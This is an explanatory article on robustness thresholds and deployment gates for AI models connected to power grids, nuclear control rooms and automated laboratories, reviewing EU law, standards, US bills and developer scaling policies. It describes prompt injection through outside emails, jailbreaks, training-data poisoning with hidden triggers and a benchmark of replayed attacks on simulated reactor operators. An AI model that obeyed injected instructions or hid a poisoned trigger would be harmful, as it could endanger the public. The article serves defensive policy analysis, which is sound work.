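# Robustness Thresholds for Connecting AI Models to Critical Infrastructure and Scientific Facilities

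## What a deployment gate is and what adversarial robustness means

A deployment gate is a rule that forbids a use of an AI model until the model has passed a specified test or its owner has provided specified evidence. Other fields have long had similar gates. A new drug, for example, stays off the market until trials have shown that it works and is tolerably safe. The gates now under discussion for AI concern high-stakes integration, meaning a connection that lets a model inform or operate equipment whose failure could cause serious harm, such as a power grid, a water plant, a nuclear reactor or an automated laboratory. These gates would require evidence of the model's adversarial robustness, which is the degree to which a system keeps behaving as intended when someone is trying to make it fail.

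The test is unusual because it involves an attacker. Unlike a storm or a worn bearing, an attacker looks for a system's weakest point and can return to it. People who agree on this still disagree about whether a gate should be imposed by lawmakers, model developers, governments as buyers, or each facility's regulators. Some engineers would put less weight on robustness and instead limit what the model can do.

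### The parts of a gate

A working gate needs five parts. The first is a trigger, such as a plan to connect a model to a control network or to widen the permissions of a model already connected. The second is a test, with a defined scope that covers either the model alone or the whole system around it, including filters and human checks. The third is a threshold, the level of robustness that must be demonstrated to pass. The fourth is someone who decides whether the model reached that threshold. The fifth is a consequence for failure, which might be a refusal, a narrower permission, a repair and a retest, or disconnection if the model is already running.

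*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory, briefly describes a deployment gate. It advises electric utilities to bring AI into operations in stages. The model first runs for some months in "shadow mode", alongside human decision-makers and without any effect on the grid. Then it recommends actions for people to approve. The utility lets the model control specific functions without approval only after it has met clear success criteria, such as recommendations that "proved correct 99% of the time in pilot".

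The trigger here is the step from approval to automation, the test is the pilot record, the threshold is 99%, and failure presumably means that people keep approving each action. The decider seems to be the utility itself. But the 99% is an illustration, not a calculated figure, and a pilot in ordinary months measures how the model performs when nobody is attacking it. Stewart and colleagues separately recommend adversarial testing during development but set no pass mark. They also list the lack of a standard way to test AI for safe grid deployment under all scenarios as an operational risk.

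The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also not set a numerical threshold. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), its standard vocabulary for attacks on AI, makes no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable, on the grounds that the answer depends heavily on the application. That is reasonable for a taxonomy, but anyone who wants a threshold for a power grid has to find it elsewhere.

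### Three degrees of connection

How strict a gate should be depends partly on what the model can do after passing it. In the loosest connection, the model reads data and advises. For example, control-room staff ask aLLarMa, a tool from the US power industry's research institute (EPRI, 2026), plain-English questions about alarms and the state of the network, and it returns summaries and charts. In a closer connection, the model proposes specific actions and a person approves or rejects each one. In the closest, which engineers call closed-loop control, the model acts by itself.

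Closeness is different from stakes. Stewart and colleagues point out that a utility can fully automate an AI that writes outage texts to customers, whereas an AI that controls a transmission breaker (a large switch on a high-voltage line) should work under human supervision. They also ranked uses of AI by how severe the consequences would be if someone exploited a weakness. Predictive maintenance ranked lowest, locating faults on a line ranked moderate to high, and autonomous real-time control of the grid ranked highest. They warn that the same use can rank differently at different utilities, depending on how staff rely on the AI.

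The boundaries between the degrees are also not sharp. An operator who reads a model's wrong summary of the alarms during a storm may open the wrong breaker, even though the model only gave advice. The value of human approval depends on how well the approver can check the model's proposals. Stewart and colleagues name two ways that ability erodes: operators may be unable to interpret the model's decisions, and over-reliance on the model may lead them to make fewer manual checks. If an operator has ten seconds for each proposal and the last five hundred were fine, the approval step probably adds little, and the model is close to acting by itself.

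Take as an example an imaginary control room that runs the transmission grid for a region of several million people. Its operators use an assistant built on a large language model. The assistant reads the operators' logs, as well as emails from outside the company, sent by neighbouring grids, power plants, contractors and equipment suppliers. It can use these to propose switching operations, which are orders to open or close particular breakers and so change the path the power takes. An operator accepts or rejects each proposal. Accepted orders go to the operational technology, meaning the computers and controllers that run the physical equipment, as distinct from the office network. Some of that equipment has interlocks, which are separate mechanisms that block a dangerous action even if the main controller commands it.

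Researchers have built similar systems. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model that proposes switching plans for public safety power shutoffs, in which a utility cuts power to some lines in high wind so that they do not start wildfires. The model learned by imitating plans from a conventional optimisation program, and existing grid-analysis tools can check its output. *GridMind* (2025) similarly uses a language model to plan the work and established solvers to do every calculation.

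Both designs protect well against a model that makes up numbers, but less well against one that someone has misled. A power-flow calculation will catch a proposal that would overload a line. It cannot show whether the reason for the proposal was true, so an unnecessary switching operation can pass every physical check.

### Kinds of attack, and whom to trust

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Safeguards here are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules that developers put in place to stop harmful use. Most jailbreaks work on one or a few requests, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemistry.

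In a prompt injection, a third-party attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a log file. This is possible because a language model receives the instructions it should follow and the material it reads as one stream of text. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but the design does not guarantee that the models will do so.

Manipulated sensor inputs are an older problem that affects simple predictive models as much as language models. Vassilev and colleagues use the term evasion for attacks that alter a deployed model's input, often in ways a person would not notice, so that the model gives a wrong answer. Stewart and colleagues describe how such attacks could affect a power grid. False temperature or vibration readings could cause a maintenance model to miss a failing machine, and false frequency readings could cause an autonomous controller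 to split off part of the grid unnecessarily.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker controls some of the training data, or the model's parameters, and so shapes what the finished model does. This is a problem for a gate because the model is already compromised when it is tested. Some poisoned models behave normally until a particular pattern appears in their input, and a test that never includes the pattern will not reveal the poisoning.

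Which of these attacks deserves the most attention depends on who is using the model. In the grid control room, the user is an employee who can already order switching by telephone, so a jailbreak would gain him very little. But the model also takes in data that can't be trusted, so the main concerns are false sensor readings, poisoning of any old logs the supplier used as training data, and prompt injection through outside emails, which almost anyone can send. A vendor's evidence that its model resists jailbreaks is of fairly little use in assessing these risks.

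In an automated laboratory it can be the other way round. There the person at the keyboard may be the danger, if he wants the equipment to make something it should not, and resistance to jailbreaks matters a great deal. (Trust can also fail in the control room, through a stolen password or a disloyal employee, so jailbreaks do not drop out entirely.)

The test also needs a definition of failure. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' aims into disrupting a system's availability, corrupting its output and extracting private information, and they add misuse for generative models. A wrong switching proposal is corrupted output. An assistant also fails if it stalls during a storm or reveals the network's layout to a stranger, and a gate that counts only wrong proposals will miss both failures.

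### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Two quite different quantities go by the name of robustness, and much of the argument about gates turns on which one a test measures.

Average-case robustness is about how rarely a system fails over a fixed sample of inputs. Let D be the inputs that the system meets in normal work, each with its usual frequency, and let F(x) be the probability that the system fails on an input x. The average-case failure rate R is the expected value of F:

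R = E[F(x)], with x drawn from D.

Worst-case robustness is about how well the system holds against the best attack available to an attacker with a stated budget. The budget, b, covers money, time, skill and access. Let S(b) be the set of all attacks within that budget, and let a(x) be the input x after attack a has altered it. The worst-case failure rate is the highest that any of these attacks achieves:

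W(b) = the maximum of E[F(a(x))] over all attacks a in S(b).

An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so W(b) is never lower than R. An attacker with a larger budget can do everything that one with a smaller budget can, so W(b) never falls as the budget grows. A claim of worst-case robustness is therefore incomplete unless it states the budget. The attack cost is the smallest budget at which W(b) reaches a level that the facility cannot accept.

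R and W(b) can be far apart. Suppose that a certain phrase, harmless in itself, occurs in 2 of every 10,000 outside emails, and that the control-room assistant makes a wrong proposal 90% of the time when the phrase occurs and 0.05% of the time when it doesn't. The average failure rate would be 0.0002 × 0.9 + 0.9998 × 0.0005, or about 0.07%. The assistant would be right more than 99.9% of the time and would easily clear a 99% threshold.

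Now suppose an attacker finds the phrase and puts it in every email he sends. The failure rate on those emails is 90%, and sending more than one makes it even more likely that at least one succeeds.

A second assistant fails more often on ordinary emails, at a rate of 0.8%. But it has no particular weak spot, and the best attack within the same budget raises its failure rate to only 3%.

| | Assistant 1 | Assistant 2 |
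| --- | --- | --- |
| Average-case failure rate | 0.07% | 0.8% |
| Worst-case failure rate within the budget | 90% | 3% |
| Passes a pilot with a 99% threshold | Yes | Yes |

Both assistants pass, and Assistant 1 looks more than ten times better in the pilot, although it is thirty times worse under attack. A longer or more careful pilot would not help much. A pilot of 1,000 emails has an 82% chance of never including the dangerous phrase (0.9998 to the power of 1,000), and if the phrase does appear, it adds only an error or two, so the results still look excellent. Training away the ordinary errors would not help much either, because it would lower R but leave W(b) unchanged.

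A test that uses hostile inputs usually measures an average over a fixed set of attacks, not the worst case. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against teams of AI operators in a simulated nuclear control room. Depending on the model, between 8.7% and 12.1% of sessions ended with the loss of a critical safety function. No session defeated all four models tested, but a third defeated at least one.

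Those percentages are attack success rates, the share of attempts in a test that succeed. At least 13 of the 149 recorded sessions succeeded against each model. An attacker who knew which sessions worked against a model could use only those, so his success rate could be much higher than 8.7%, though how much higher depends on whether the same session works twice. An adaptive attacker, one who changes the attack in response to the defence, could also write new sessions for that model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and caution against reading their benchmark as a worst-case measure.

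The budget should also include what the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send queries and see the answers. Testers use white-box attacks to find out how well a system withstands "worst-case adversaries". Black-box attacks are closer to what most outsiders can do. Whoever sets a gate has to state which kind of attack it assumes, because the same assistant might well pass under one assumption and fail under the other.

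### How far models are connected already

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in a workshop report that infrastructure operators had used predictive AI for years, including for cyber defence, and that generative models and agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) were new. The financial benefits are still easiest to see in forecasting. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports savings of $20 million from dispatch optimisation, the choice of which power plants run when, and of up to $100,000 an hour from better forecasts. The hourly figure is the most that Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, might pay for emergency power when a forecast falls short on a very hot or very cold day, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*.

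Generative models have reached the control room more recently. In July 2025 Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) described California's grid operator as the first in the United States to use them there, with a pilot for managing outages. A year later the system was in daily use, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. The operator receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generating equipment out of service and another 200 for transmission lines. Each night the AI agents check more than 500 of the next day's outages against past cases and flag anomalies, in under eight minutes. Human reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, which supplies the system, and he gives figures for its speed but none for errors or resistance to attack.

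This system, with its trusted reviewers and large volume of incoming requests, is probably the closest one in service to the imaginary control room. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* singles it out because most AI tools in the energy sector only forecast, while this one also makes real-time recommendations to operators. It runs in the supplier's data centres, so the grid operator's data stays on that network. Khuhro describes another way to contain data, in which the utility runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. This protects the data, but anyone who works out which model the utility chose then has much of the knowledge needed for a white-box attack.

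*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that researchers at Argonne National Laboratory built GridMind as a "reasoning co-pilot" for grid operators, and that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to support operators in real time. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a research review, finds that AI systems are generally moving from passive analysis towards agents that call on other software and coordinate several steps, and that this shift brings new kinds of systemic failure. Santee Cooper intends to let agents carry out multi-step processes autonomously, although Utility Dive could not get the company to say which ones. None of these accounts describes a language model that opens and closes breakers with no person involved.

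Laboratories had already gone further, at least in demonstrations. In 2023 a group at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to robotic laboratory equipment, and the system planned and carried out chemical reactions.

Nobody seems to have a full count of the uses of AI in critical infrastructure, even for electricity. In September 2026 New York's utility regulator ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of how they use AI because, as Utility Dive reports, the extent "remains unclear". The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published with cyber agencies from several countries, gives advice to owners who want AI near physical equipment. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), who propose a set of resilience measures in *Load-Bearing*, judge that adoption in the United States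 is growing faster than the ability to manage the risks. They compare this adoption to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still have.

Utilities are limiting their use of AI because of uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit, according to Wilden (2026) in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Such a utility would struggle to tell a successful attack from an ordinary mistake.

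## The case for a legal robustness requirement

A utility that cannot reconstruct what an AI system read or did will also struggle to judge such a system before buying it. This is one reason some people want lawmakers to mandate a robustness threshold. They argue that an AI model connected to a grid or a water plant can do irreversible harm, much of it to people who had no say in the purchase. They add that attackers look for the weakest product, and buyers can't tell which products are weak. The law already requires sellers of other dangerous products, such as medicines and airliners, to get approval before anyone uses them, so in their view it should also require sellers of high-stakes AI systems to show that those systems withstand attack.

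### Do the premises hold?

The claim about harm is stronger on who would suffer than on whether the harm would be irreversible. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, partly because an alarm program in an Ohio control room had failed without anyone noticing. Most of them had power again within two days, but Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights Out*, estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City. A successful attack on a grid would probably have similar results, with power restored but some people permanently harmed.

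Courts do not reliably make utilities pay for such harm. During New York's 1977 blackout, a tenant named Julius Strauss fell on unlit stairs in his building. He sued the electricity company, Consolidated Edison, which courts had already held grossly negligent. New York's highest court ruled in 1985 that the company owed him nothing, because his landlord was the customer for the lighting on the stairs. A company that will not have to pay for much of the damage has too little reason to spend money preventing it. This seems the best argument for a rule that applies in advance, but it does not justify applying the rule to the many uses of AI that would hurt only the buyer if they failed.

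Whether attackers target the weakest product depends on what they want. A gang that will take a ransom from any utility picks the easiest one. A government that wants to black out a particular city has to attack whatever product that city's utility runs. But grids are connected, and the 2003 blackout spread from Ohio to seven other states and Ontario, so a weak product at a neighbouring utility may be enough. A legal minimum helps here because it improves the weakest products rather than the average. It could backfire if only two or three suppliers can afford certification, because more control rooms would then run the same assistant and one flaw would expose all of them.

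In economics, the claim about buyers goes back at least to *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which showed that when buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, they will not pay extra for a good one, so sellers of good cars leave the market. The same problem applies to robustness. A buyer who ran a pilot of the two assistants compared earlier would choose the one that fails 90% of the time under attack. A large utility could hire its own attackers to find this weakness, but a small town's water company probably could not.

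Buyers' ignorance alone, though, only justifies making sellers publish the results of attack tests and leaving the choice to the buyer. The case for banning untested products also depends on the harm to others, because a utility might knowingly buy a weak product if other people will bear most of the loss.

The comparison with other products is the weakest part of the argument. Regulators approve medicines and airliners before use, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards and can sell them without an agency's prior approval. Existing law therefore offers precedents for both strict and light requirements. Most of these products also face no intelligent adversary, so their test results stay valid for longer than those of AI models.

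The closest precedent for a test against an attacker may be the rating of burglary safes. UL, an American testing company, gives its TL-30 rating to safes whose doors resist skilled testers with hand and power tools for 30 minutes of working time. This tests the worst case within stated limits on time and tools. However, these ratings spread without a general law, mainly because insurers charged less to cover better safes. The comparison fails because a burglary mostly hurts the safe's owner and his insurer, while a blackout hurts people like Strauss.

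### What the EU AI Act demands

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most developed law of this kind. It puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider (the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name) must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions for use.

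The Act's use of the word "robustness" is confusing because its rules on robustness mostly concern accidents. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and a provider can achieve this through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

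Article 15 of the Act covers deliberate attacks, and therefore adversarial robustness, under cybersecurity. A high-risk system must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use poisoned training data, poisoned components or deceptive inputs, steal confidential information, or exploit flaws in the model. A supplier could therefore have excellent evidence of "robustness" in the Act's sense that doesn't show a buyer whether the system can resist attack.

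*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and notes that researchers had paid them little attention. Prompt injection is not on the list, though it probably counts as an input designed to make the model err. Jailbreaks are harder to fit within the wording, because a laboratory employee who talks a model into making something dangerous is an authorised user and so arguably not an "unauthorised third party".

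The Act sets no numerical robustness threshold, for fairly good reasons. Article 15 applies to software that screens job applicants or marks exams as well as to systems that protect a power grid, and a single maximum failure rate would be far too strict for some of these or dangerously loose for others. For decades, EU product legislation has also set essential requirements and left technical standards to describe how to meet them. The JRC, the Commission's in-house research service, described the AI Act in these terms in 2024. At that time there was also no agreed way to measure robustness. Article 15 requires the Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that good ones did not yet exist.

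### Which infrastructure the Act covers

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. The infrastructure entry covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether a system used in these settings is covered therefore depends largely on whether it counts as a "safety component".

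The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain how to read the AI Act's high-risk rules, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* draws from the draft three conditions that an AI system for critical infrastructure must meet to be high-risk: it must be intended as a safety component, serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and be used by an organisation that its government has formally designated as a "critical entity". The same product can therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another.

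The draft reads "safety component" narrowly. A system has to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly, so tools that merely inform, support or optimise fall outside, as do tools used only for cybersecurity. The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* show where this leads:

| In scope | Out of scope |
| --- | --- |
| AI that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | AI that analyses traffic flow but changes nothing directly |
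| AI acting as a pressure sensor in a water system | AI that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline |
| AI that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | AI that detects grid anomalies for a human operator to check |
| AI surveillance guarding the perimeter of electricity infrastructure | AI that warns the grid control centre of a coming outage |

The two grid anomaly examples are very hard to tell apart, since in both a person looks at what the system found and decides what to do.

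The Commission's treatment of outage warnings is also questionable. It reasons that a warning tool is one precaution among several and does not act by itself, so even if the tool wrongly predicts an outage, "no outage is created". This addresses false alarms but not missed outages. In 2003 the Ohio operators relied on a warning tool that stopped giving warnings. An attacker who could silence such a tool could do harm even though the tool does not act by itself. The Commission is right that other safeguards may catch the problem, but whether they do depends on the control room, and its example excludes the whole class of outage-warning tools.

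In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used only for the non-safety side of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience do not qualify. But another paragraph brings back any system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. The Commission published its draft guidelines before this text existed, and they were still in draft in September 2026.

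The assistant in the imaginary control room reads outside emails and proposes switching operations. Its supplier would describe it as a convenience for busy operators, and the Commission's draft puts one kind of grid assistant, which predicts consumption and gives recommendations, out of scope. A critic would answer that a wrong switching order can cut off a hospital, so a malfunction endangers health. Both readings seem reasonable, but the supplier decides first and has an obvious interest in the one with lighter requirements.

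Annex III of the EU AI Act has no entry for laboratories, so it mostly does not cover scientific facilities. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A laboratory robot might still fall under EU machinery law, but the Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

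### Who carries out the assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets legal requirements. For infrastructure systems, the provider does the assessment itself by checking its design and documents against the Act, then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Within Annex III, outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems, as the European Parliament and Council confirm in the preamble to the Omnibus. An AI component in a product with its own safety law, such as a lift, follows that product's procedure, which may involve an outside body.

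For critical infrastructure, the supplier runs the test, interprets the threshold and decides whether its product has passed. National authorities can later investigate, take the product off the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers are a real deterrent, but they take effect after the model is connected, and an authority has to notice the problem first.

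The Act's preamble presents self-assessment as suitable for an initial phase, on the grounds that outside certifiers have limited experience with these risks. This is reasonable, because a certifier who has never attacked a language model would add cost and perhaps false confidence.

A utility can also become the provider unintentionally if it uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. It then needs evidence about a model that someone else built. The Omnibus helps the utility by requiring the original provider to pass on technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. However, the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, which a developer could presumably do with a sentence in its terms of use. Companies that supply a model for use inside a high-risk system must still agree in writing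 what information and access they will give.

Under a separate duty in the Act, in force since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out and document adversarial testing. That testing covers large-scale risks from the model as a whole. It does not check whether an email can persuade the model to open a breaker, and it has no numerical pass mark either.

Suppliers can also comply through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets that Act's conditions counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This saves suppliers from proving the same thing twice, but protection against attacks on AI may then depend on how well the people applying a general security law understand those attacks.

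### Dates and missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply to infrastructure from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that have their own safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption applies to a type of system rather than to individual copies, so a supplier that lawfully sells one unit of its control-room assistant in November 2027 can go on selling identical units for years without meeting Article 15.

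This gives suppliers a reason to leave their assistants unchanged. An unchanged assistant becomes easier to attack as attack methods improve, but replacing its language model with a more robust one might count as a significant change and trigger the full set of duties. The strength of this incentive will depend largely on how authorities treat such replacements.

The EU gave the lack of standards as one of its main reasons for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated since, records that in May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to produce standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. A standard matters legally because, once the Commission has checked it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities then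 treat the provider as complying with whatever the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

One such standard exists so far, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, and applies to every sector.

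The relevant standard for adversarial robustness is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is the May 2026 version, with the working number prEN 18282. It lists measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each attack in Article 15. It fills at least one gap in the Act by defining prompt injection, covering both instructions the attacker types and instructions the attacker plants in documents. It has clauses on adversarial testing, on what testers should assume the attacker knows and on acceptance criteria. It also promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, though these need not be numerical.

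The draft offers no guarantee against all possible attacks, on the grounds that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable for some kind of system, the provider may use another measure and justify it in its technical documentation. This is sensible for such a young field, but an infrastructure provider assesses itself, so the justification may well go unread outside the company until something has gone wrong.

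iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a catalogue entry, lists publication for 12 January 2027. The quality standard took about two and a half months to get from publication to legal effect. At the same pace the cybersecurity standard would count from about the end of March, which leaves providers roughly eight months before the rules apply. Given the record so far, it could easily be later.

To speed up their work, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that AI standards that pass public consultation could skip the usual formal vote. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments made during the consultation would then wait for the next version. If that happens here, a weak attack test could take effect even though an expert had correctly warned about it.

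In practice, the people who write these standards decide what "appropriate" means. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU's institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Proposals for outside certifiers

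American proposals put more weight on outside checking. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the same year, would assign testing to the Department of Energy. AIUC-1 is a private scheme from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents. The table describes both bills as introduced.

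| | Test | Threshold | Certifier | Legal effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, infrastructure | Provider's check against the Act's requirements | "Appropriate level" | The provider | Condition of sale or use from December 2027 |
| California Senate Bill 813 | Whatever the certifier's approved plan lays down | Set by each certifier | Private body licensed by the attorney general | Voluntary; gives a defence in injury and damage lawsuits |
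| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Government evaluation, including adversarial testing | None; developers must take part | Department of Energy | No deployment without taking part; fines of at least $1 million a day |
| AIUC-1 | Audit of safeguards plus repeated adversarial tests | A list of requirements | Accredited private auditor | None by statute; works through contracts and insurance |

The Californian design is attractive because certifiers could update their tests much faster than a legislature could, and several could try different methods. Its weakness is that a developer would choose and pay its own certifier. Credit-rating agencies worked on the same terms before 2008 and gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. The attorney general could withdraw a careless certifier's licence, but might not discover the carelessness until someone attacked a certified model.

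The reward also fits poorly with the argument for certification, which starts from people who cannot get compensation when a system they did not buy hurts them. A certificate that helps the developer defeat their lawsuits makes this problem worse, unless it prevents more injuries than it leaves uncompensated.

The federal bill has the strongest sanction and an independent tester, but it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of what they are connected to. It would therefore miss a small model trained to propose switching plans, while covering a very large chatbot with no connection to infrastructure. It also requires that models be tested but not that they pass. The test results could support a proper threshold later, and the bill would have the department propose a permanent oversight system, which might include licensing.

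AIUC-1 resembles the safe ratings. An insurer that pays when an agent fails has reason to want a demanding test, and it can raise its prices without waiting for a law. This probably works well for an agent that handles refunds, but it works less well for one connected to a grid, because an insurer has little reason to test for losses it won't have to cover. Insurance policies have a maximum payout, which the losses from a regional blackout would exceed many times over. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London market has also required its standalone cyber policies to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks.

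### Does a certificate need a number?

None of these schemes sets a maximum attack success rate, and critics say that their certificates cover only procedure. The EU's first standard, for example, concerns quality management. A company can have an excellent quality management system, with trained staff, clear responsibilities and complete records, and still sell an assistant that fails 90% of the time when an attacker finds the right phrase.

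Defenders of a legal requirement reasonably argue that anyone who must test for prompt injection will at least find the obvious holes, and that a company that has recorded a bad result will struggle to tell a court it did not know. But if the law demanded an attack success rate below 1% on a fixed set of attacks, developers would train their models against that set, and the measured rate would fall without making adaptive attacks much harder. The legal requirement can stay general while the technical standards under it become more exact as measurement improves. Industrial safety standards already grade safety functions by how rarely they may fail, although those grades cover faults, not attacks.

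Separately from Article 15, the Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested it. A grid operator could use this information to compare two products, but only if both suppliers had used similar attacks and similar budgets. A common test method would therefore help buyers even without an agreed pass mark.

Judging safety case by case, without a numerical threshold, works best when someone independent can review the results and refuse approval. A drug regulator judges many applications this way, and its judgement is credible because it does not sell the drug. For AI in critical infrastructure, the EU AI Act requires neither a numerical threshold nor an independent assessor, so a supplier that finds a 3% or even a 30% failure rate under attack decides for itself whether that rate is appropriate. Adding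 either requirement would make the certificate much more informative. Independent assessment may be quicker to introduce, because the Act already allows the Commission to extend it to infrastructure systems without a new law, though the assessors would need to know how to attack a model.

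## The case for developers setting their own gates

Under the EU's rules, the supplier of a control-room assistant judges its own product. Another approach is to rely on the company that trained the language model inside that product. The developer can attack the model before anyone else has access to it and can often repair a weakness in days, while a standards body may take years to revise a document. Several large developers already set their own gates in documents called scaling policies or frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities that would require stronger safeguards.

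### How a scaling policy works

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The mechanism in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) starts with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the existing safeguards would no longer be enough. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

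Anthropic tests its models against these thresholds. If the company cannot show that a model falls well short of a threshold, it must act as though the model has crossed it and put stronger safeguards in place. For the weapons threshold, these safeguards are called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, and include one standard against misuse and another against theft of the model. Anthropic must then assess whether its safeguards meet those standards.

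Anthropic's policy has all five parts of a gate. The trigger is the model's ability, the test is the assessment of the safeguards, and the threshold is the ASL-3 standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, decide together. If the safeguards fall short, Anthropic must promptly reduce the risk by other means until the safeguards are ready.

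### Why developers prefer arguments to numbers

The ASL-3 standard against misuse contains no number for robustness. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the company could not base one on real-world statistics, because nobody had established empirically that AI helps individuals build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had no data comparable to a bank's, which can choose a tolerable rate of card fraud because it sees thousands of frauds a year and knows what each one costs.

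Developers also argue that tests and attacks change too fast for fixed numbers. Anthropic's early experience gives this some support. Its first policy required tests every three months and a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late because staff were improving them, and that in one area its methods did not allow predictions confident enough to establish the buffer. It lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer.

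Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes further and no longer lists the specific controls that future models will need, because the company found such lists "overly rigid". It instead describes what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk and which attackers that argument should cover.

Rapid change is a good reason to revise a number often, but not to avoid publishing one. The lack of data is a better objection, since a number without evidence may reassure people more than it should. Still, Anthropic could admit to being three days late only because its old policy contained a deadline, and it is much harder to catch a company failing to make a "strong argument".

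### From "persistent attempts" to a baseline

The 2.x versions of Anthropic's policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. Under two of the detailed criteria, testers playing attackers (red-teaming) had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently, and Anthropic had to find and repair jailbreaks promptly.

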